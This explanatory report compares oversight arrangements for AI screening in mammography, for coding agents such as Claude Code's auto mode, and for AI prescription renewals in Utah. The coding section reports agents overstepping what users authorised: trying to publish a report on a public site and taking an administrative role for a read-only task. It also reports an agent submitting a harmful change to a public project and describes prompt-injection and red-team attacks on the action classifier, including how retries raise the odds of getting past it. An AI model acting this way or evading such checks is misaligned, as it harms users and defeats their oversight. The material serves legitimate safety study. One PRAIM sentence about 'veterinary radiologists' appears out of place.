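| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

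The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers because AI-supported reading saves work. The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so they could call AI-supported reading non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than this margin. They could not claim a reduction because the interval includes 1.

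In a group of this size, a 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant about 19 more women with them. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how short of radiologists a screening programme is. A programme with plenty of radiologists might reasonably set a stricter margin.

Some accounts of the trial go further than its data. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which carries The Lancet's press text, presents the 12% difference as a reduction caused by the AI. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), correctly calls it nonsignificant. If the true rates were exactly those observed, a trial would need more than half a million women for the upper limit of the confidence interval to fall below 1. Britain's EDITH trial may be large enough, with 700,000 women at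 30 sites according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). It was about to start recruiting in November 2026, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*. However, EDITH replaces the second reader with software, so it will not test MASAI's way of allocating readers.

The rise in the catch rate is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Gommers and colleagues divided the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The rate therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If screening had found 338 cancers and interval cancers had stayed at 93, the rate would have been 78.4%, so about two thirds of the improvement does not depend on any fall in interval cancers.

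Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so, chance aside, most of the extra ones would have caused no symptoms for at least two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding those early may spare a woman harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and there is mixed evidence on whether screening with AI found more of these. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers (in situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue), which is reassuring. But the AI group had 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade, compared with 67 in the other group, the largest increase of any grade. If the women in the AI group have fewer cancers at their next screening, earlier detection is probably the main reason for the extra cancers.

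Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions have already started to introduce AI-supported screening.

### An independent reader and a safety net

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm that tested AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed it, with the AI's marks in view, and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

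The AI and one radiologist found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). The AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, but the AI and one radiologist missed eight that the second radiologist had found. The AI and one radiologist flagged 21% more examinations than two radiologists, but recalls fell by 4% because the discussions ruled out so many false alarms. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the hospital now uses the AI in place of one radiologist in its routine screening.

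The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), used AI both before and after radiologists read the images. It analysed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where two radiologists read every examination independently. Before the reading, the software tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist. After the reading, if a radiologist had judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Eisemann and colleagues call this the safety net.

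The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment for 1,077 of these women, recalled 541 and found cancer in 204. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists accepted almost half the alerts, whereas the veterinary radiologists who answered first seldom changed their answers towards the AI's. PRAIM's alerts were rare and came only when the software was confident, which may have made them harder to dismiss.

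| | MASAI | ScreenTrustCAD | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading each image with AI support | One or two, depending on the score | One | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.5 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 20.9 and 19.4 | 28.0 and 29.3 | 37.4 and 38.3 |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Same women, all readers | Radiologists chose when to use AI |

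These gains cannot be used to rank the three arrangements, because the studies used different software in programmes with different recall practices. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, advises against averaging the results of MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD because the two studies were designed to answer different questions.

PRAIM's result also depends on a statistical adjustment, which accounts for about half of the estimated benefit. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to another program for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 6.0 without it. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who had read each examination and how the software had classified it, and the result held up in several checks.

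### Which cancers each arrangement can miss

MASAI is weakest when a cancer scores 9 or less and the only radiologist overlooks it. Better software may not help much with these cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of a model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version scored 93.5% of screen-detected cancers at 10, up from 87.1% with the older one. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the cancers that people had missed would still have gone to a single reader.

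Many of those cancers may have been impossible to see. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. Other cancers leave subtle signs, as invasive lobular cancers sometimes do. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in MASAI's AI group and 40 in the other group, a difference that could be chance but deserves watching.

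Under ScreenTrustCAD's arrangement, a programme misses the cancers that only the second radiologist would have noticed. It can also miss cancers that the AI flags correctly but radiologists then dismiss in discussion. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that radiologists dismissed AI flags more readily because they knew two colleagues had already passed the image. In a later paper, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), they report that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. This could be because radiologists held AI flags to a higher standard in the discussions, or because the AI's flags were more reliable.

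In PRAIM, the "normal" tag could lead radiologists to miss cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. That saves time, but the published counts suggest that some cancers may have been missed. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The counts are small and the two groups had a different mix of radiologists, so the difference is only a reason to look further. Even if the tag did lead radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net helped them find more than ten times as many.

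Radiologists also rejected 1,156 safety net alerts, and some of those women may have had cancer. Follow-up over two to three years should show how many.

A programme could save far more work by leaving some images to the software alone. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings and screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, with 47% fewer recalls. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of three-dimensional mammograms in which a similar step cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

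All three are calculations from data on images that people had read. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an early retrospective study suggesting that radiologists could skip the 60% of images with the lowest scores without missing any cancer that screening would have found. PRAIM's "normal" group was about as large a share but contained at least 45 cancers, which we know about only because radiologists still read those images.

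### Interval cancers as a slow audit

Cancer registries give breast screening a more complete record of missed cancers than a random sample of unflagged cases could. A missed cancer that keeps growing usually causes symptoms, the woman sees a doctor, and a registry records the diagnosis regardless of what the software or the radiologists decided. Researchers can then link the registry to the screening records to find each woman's image, the score the software gave it and the radiologists who read it.

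This amounts to a retrospective review of every clear result, including those nobody doubted at the time. It also tests the whole screening process, because interval cancers should rise if radiologists become careless with low-scoring images or a consensus meeting dismisses too many flags, even if the software is as accurate as before.

But the audit is slow. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and its final results appeared in January 2026, by which time a programme might well have replaced the software. Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. This can show what new software would flag, but not how radiologists would respond. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports a British analysis with the same limit, in which AI detected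 25% of interval cancers in old scans with 39 months of follow-up.

The audit also needs a comparison group. A longer gap between screenings leaves more time for interval cancers to appear, so a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 means little without the rate among similar women on the same schedule. ScreenTrustCAD cannot supply this comparison because every woman in it went through all three readings. If a cancer appears later, we know only that the combined process did not catch it, not which pair of readers would have done better.

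Some interval cancers are not a reader's mistake, because the tumour did not show on the mammogram. These women needed a different test, and AI can help choose who gets one. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports a Swedish randomised trial of 1,315 women with clear mammograms whom software had rated at high risk. Over 27 months, 26.1 per 1,000 of those without an extra MRI scan had either an interval cancer, an invasive tumour over 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes. Among those offered the scan, the figure was 4.8 per 1,000.

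Few fields have records as good as those in breast cancer screening. Such records require harm that becomes visible whatever the check decided, someone who records it for everyone, and a link back to the original decision. Bowel cancer screening comes close, because registries also record cancers that appear after a clear result. Banks find out about card fraud sooner, often within weeks, because customers dispute payments they did not make. Lenders have only part of the record, since they see which borrowers default but never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

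Airport security has almost no comparable record of what it misses, because a forbidden item that gets past the scanner leaves no trace if it is never used. AI agents fall somewhere in between, since users soon notice a deleted database but may never find out that a file was leaked. No registry records such cases as completely as cancer registries record tumours.

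## Coding agents: approving each action, the plan or the finished work

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on a developer's computer until it has finished a task. Its user can approve each action before it happens, approve a plan before the work starts, check the work at intervals, or review the finished code. The evidence on how to review coding agents comes mostly from experiments, usage logs and the companies that sell the agents.

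### A prompt for every command

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, at first needed approval for nearly every action. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one that deletes a folder). The agent shows the command and waits for the user to allow it, refuse it or tell the program to stop asking about commands of that kind. Work stops while the user is away, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day.

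Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve most of them.

The settings people choose are better evidence of approval fatigue, because many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Nearly all of these users had allowed either any command or any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

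### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves actions instead of the user. The classifier is a second language model that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Anthropic's *permission modes* page now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations with Anthropic's health-privacy configuration, which still start with manual approval.

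The March design works as follows:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. So do edits to files inside the project, because version control lets the user review and undo them.
2. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a quick first pass, which answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass objects, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer decides.
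4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the person takes over again. If the agent is running with no user present, the process stops.

When auto mode flags an action, the agent usually just tries again, whereas most pre-screening sends each flag to a reviewer. Auto mode can therefore tolerate many more false alarms for each real find. In Anthropic's March tests, the two passes together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of dangerous ones. If, hypothetically, one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about five false alarms for every dangerous action it caught. A person who had to read every alarm might soon stop reading carefully.

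The drawback is that the person mostly hears about agents that are stuck, and seldom about actions that were hard to judge. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes a prototype closer to ordinary pre-screening, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode became available. Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default.

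To keep the classifier from anchoring on the agent's view of its own work, Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Otherwise, the agent could persuade the classifier to approve an action, or hidden instructions in a web page could influence both models. When the engineers put this material back in, the classifier did worse on real cases of agents overstepping. By contrast, the language model that advised physicians did see their diagnoses.

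Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on only 52 such real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them but wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

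### What 1,053 testers approved

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

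The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%), and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in a hundred. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, like the face recognition errors that remained at the strictest settings. But if the testers shared a small set of planted commands, one or two confusing ones could account for the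 whole pattern.

Because of this overlap, people would have added little as a safety net behind the classifier. If both had checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. That gain of about half a percentage point would have meant interrupting a person for every command. A person who saw only a handful of doubtful actions each day might do much better, but the experiment did not test this.

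Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

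Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failure, because testers let through five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their daily work, while others may have misunderstood the command or felt that nothing was at stake. A company that just cut the number of prompts might therefore see only a modest improvement.

### How far the result carries

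Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that people are poor at approving commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. Developers may read a prompt more carefully when it names their own customer database. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the study cannot distinguish people who never read the prompts from people who read them and misjudged one.

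The comparison omits how often the testers refused harmless commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have had the same catch rate without being able to recognise danger. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for a classifier to catch. An agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. The classifier's March version missed 17% of those mistakes, while the later version missed 11% of the planted commands in this study.

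*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming commands and that auto mode is an improvement. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as the announcement, Willison (2026) points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent evidence on prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it will read. Anthropic had commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to make 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was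 still only 0.09%, so in that test the models themselves provided almost all the protection and the classifier had few attacks left to stop.

Attackers who study the classifier find more gaps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Across those attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

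A persistent agent also gets several attempts before a person is alerted. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, the agent would succeed within three attempts about 30% of the time. An agent that keeps trying much the same thing would probably succeed less often, because a classifier that has blocked a command once is likely to block it again. Success could be more frequent for an agent that learns from the reasons given for each block.

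Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

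Unlike the tester study's results, these figures don't come from an artificial setting, but people chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who routinely uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm only because the work is riskier. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share of those sessions with serious harm falls even if auto mode is no safer.

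Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, although people caught little in its own experiment. That result doesn't necessarily contradict the recommendation, because an engineer checking ten commands on a system they know is in a very different position from a tester facing a sixtieth prompt in someone else's project.

### Approving the plan

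Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to take a single action and 39% of plans. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can let the work proceed in auto mode, choose to approve each edit, or return the plan with comments.

People reject plans because they have changed their minds, prefer another approach or want more detail. Few of the rejected plans would have done any harm, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans. Still, a rate that high suggests that people don't approve plans by reflex. A plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and concerns things the user knows better than the agent does, such as what the software is for. Asking for a different plan also takes little effort because no code has to be rewritten.

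A plan leaves out what the agent will do when something goes wrong. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude tried to upload a report to a company drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. In another case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. For either task, a user could have approved a sensible plan that gave no hint of the dangerous step.

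Plan review therefore works well with an automated check on each action. The person decides whether the task and the approach are right, and the software checks for steps that go beyond them. The weak point is judging what the person has consented to, which is also where the classifier made most of its mistakes. Both the agent and the classifier could treat approval of a plan to "deploy the update" as permission for a great many commands.

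Some effects are hard to predict even from the exact command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) therefore puts the decision after a trial run. An automated approver lets the command run in an isolated environment, examines what it changed, and then keeps the changes or rolls them back. This suits commands whose damage stays inside the environment, but it would not help with a message that has already reached someone outside.

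### Reading the record of a task

A user who lets an agent run unattended can later check its record, which usually lists and explains its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well this works in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and can also run code. The tasks were everyday web research, so the results apply to coding only by analogy.

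In the first experiment, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Several people complained that the record was long and repetitive, which made it hard to return to after doing something else.

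The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though they took longer with the list. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which emphasised the process, did worst.

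For the third experiment, the researchers built the requirements and assumptions into the full record, with links to the evidence for each. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Those who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a change to mean much in a group this size.

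The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The slight gain in accuracy with the tidier display came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had wrongly rejected with the original. The tidier display also made them faster and more confident, even when they were wrong. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

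These participants caught 13 of the 24 errors, far better than the testers' record with dangerous commands. But they knew their job was to find mistakes and had about five minutes for each answer, and half the answers contained an error. Few developers would check an agent's finished work under such favourable conditions.

### When to look in on a long task

Users who can spare only a few checks during a long task also have to decide when to make them. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, treat this as an optimisation problem. An agent builds something in a fixed number of steps, and a person who knows what the result should be reviews it a fixed number of times. Each review lets the agent correct earlier work and continue with a better idea of what the person wants. The aim is to minimise

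total loss = error left in the finished work + cost of the reviews.

Suppose an agent takes *d* steps before a review. If *ρ*(*r*) is the expected error in the *r*th step since the previous review, and *κ* is the share of error that a review leaves behind, the error remaining from those steps is *κ* × (*ρ*(1) + *ρ*(2) + … + *ρ*(*d*)). Any steps after the last review keep all of their error. Because *ρ* rises with every step, one long gap produces more error than two short ones, which favours even spacing. But a later review takes more work because the person has a longer draft to read, which favours reviewing earlier. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never get shorter as the task goes on, a result they call the nonuniformity principle.

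The model makes five assumptions:

1. What the person wants from a later step does not depend on what the agent has produced since the last review.
2. The expected error depends only on the number of steps since the last review, and not on how far along the task is.
3. Every review removes the same share of the error in the steps it covers.
4. The expected error grows with each step that the agent takes alone.
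5. A review costs more the later it comes.

Consider a task with ten steps and three reviews, where *ρ*(*r*) = *r*, each review leaves 20% of the error, and a review after step *s* adds 0.4 × *s* to the loss. The best schedule is to review after steps 1, 4 and 9, for a total loss of 11.0. Reviewing after steps 3, 6 and 9 is almost as good, with a loss of 11.8. Bunching the reviews is much worse, with a loss of 16.6 after steps 7, 8 and 9 and 31.0 after steps 1, 2 and 3. But if the loss added by a review rises steeply enough with *s*, the model puts every review at the very beginning.

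The fifth assumption may not hold for code, because developers often read only what has changed since they last looked, so a late review need not take longer than an early one. If review time depends on the amount of new work instead of the total, the reason for reviewing more often at the start disappears, and it is best to space reviews as evenly as possible. The third assumption leaves out fatigue and also requires that the agent can fix any problems found in review. That is reasonable for a badly organised web page but not for a deleted database. The principle is therefore more useful for keeping a project on course than for stopping dangerous actions, each of which needs a check beforehand.

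Luo and Ding tested the idea on ten-step tasks in which language models played the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. One task was to write the related-work section of 40 research papers. Without any review, the results scored 3.9 out of 10. With three reviews, they scored between 4.9 and 5.1, and the differences between review schedules were within the margin of error. Early reviews helped mainly by giving the simulated reviewer less to read.

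Timing mattered more in the second task, building ten web pages. Pages scored 4.4 without review and 7.7 with reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6. Evenly spaced reviews, after steps 2, 5 and 8, led to a score of 7.6, and another schedule with widening gaps (steps 1, 4 and 9) led to 7.0. Pages scored 6.2 when all three reviews came at the very start and 6.6 when they came near the end. These results give little reason to worry about the exact spacing of reviews as long as they are not all at one end, though it is unknown whether tired people with other work to do would show the same pattern.

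### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read, discuss and approve before it joins the shared code. This review is an approval gate for a coding agent's code, but it is retrospective for everything the agent did while writing it. A reviewer can reject a faulty function, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting or publishing a file along the way. Catching those actions requires a check at the time or monitoring afterwards.

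*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a public target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month.

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
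|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer doubled. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of the tools. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may or may not have involved AI.

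The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment, so almost none of the extra reviews left a record of the reviewer's thinking. These silent approvals don't prove neglect, because a reviewer may have read the code carefully before approving it.

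The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number tripled, which implies that about nine times as many went without human review as before. Late in the period, the company also began letting AI approve some changes outright. Among the pull requests that people did review, those the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

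Despite this, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one, usually because it broke something) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end than at the start. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human review had been catching many serious and obvious faults that the automated reviewers missed, reverts and bug fixes should have become more common as it declined. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

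A revert rate is still a poor measure of what review misses. A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The rate therefore leaves out security holes that nobody has found yet and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Unlike an entry in a cancer registry, a revert depends on the attention of the same developers who now read less of the code. The total number of faults can also rise while the rate stays steady. Reverts per developer increased by an estimated 1.4 times, even as reverts fell as a share of all changes.

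Counting reverts doesn't measure all the benefits of review. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, so that more than one person can fix it in an emergency. If an agent writes a change, another model reviews it and a person approves it without comment, perhaps nobody at the company understands it.

Open-source projects face some of the same pressures. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, and 77.8% said that more pull requests needed review since AI-authored ones had become common. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without an explicit review. Such pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little previous stake in the code than when they came from core members, although newcomers' work would normally seem to need more checking.

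How often code is reviewed depends on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. In these repositories, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and this share held steady as AI tools spread. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

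Human review of finished code can still stop a deliberate attack. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* discloses that, during a test, an AI agent submitted a harmful change to a public project and a maintainer refused it.

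## AI prescriptions in Utah: from approval in advance to sampled checks

Utah has begun to let AI prescribe medicine under schedules that reduce human review in phases. Physicians first approve every prescription, then review every one after the AI has issued it, and finally check only a sample. To move to the next phase, a company must convince the state that its system works, mostly by showing that physicians agree with it. The schedules therefore rely on a few hundred reviewed prescriptions, which are weak evidence when the errors that matter are rare.

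### The agreement with Doctronic

The longest-running pilot belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The pilot's terms are in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed in October 2025 despite the title. The state agreed that, for 12 months, it would not enforce certain licensing rules against the AI's renewals. The service started in January 2026. It covers about 190 common medicines and can renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

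Patients prove their identity and photograph a pill bottle or an old label. The software looks up their dispensing record, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in their health. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it prepares the prescription for the patient's pharmacy. What physicians do next depends on the phase:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
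2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

In every phase, a case can reach a physician by three routes. The AI must refer a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts (for example, the dispensing record shows a newer dose than the bottle), or the patient may be having a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to Doctronic's physicians, which makes the pharmacy a last check before the patient gets the medicine. All three routes depend on a person or the software noticing a problem in the particular case. In the last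 phase, the sample is the only routine human check on renewals where neither did.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, but the signed agreement specifies 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions of any kind, but the state has since amended the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. Each move still needs the Office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (a sedative used in headache tablets).

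Sources also disagree about the second phase, but the evidence better supports full review after the event. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase, the state described it in much the same way in April 2026, and the Office's list of amendments includes no change to it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes it as a check on 10% of cases.

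### Two other schedules

Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI must immediately hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla Health's AI has a different job because it writes first prescriptions for acne, with no earlier doctor's decision to rely on. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* that adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is pregnant or has severe acne.

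| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve in advance | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
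| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |
| Latest phase on record | Approval in advance (August 2026) | None given in the state's summary | Approval in advance (October 2026) |

Accounts of Nolla's later phases differ as well. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample, while Lund and the state describe weekly reviews followed by a monthly sample. Nolla announced its launch on 5 October 2026 and must spend at least four weeks in the first phase and eight in the second. Doctronic's original 12 months also ended that month, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

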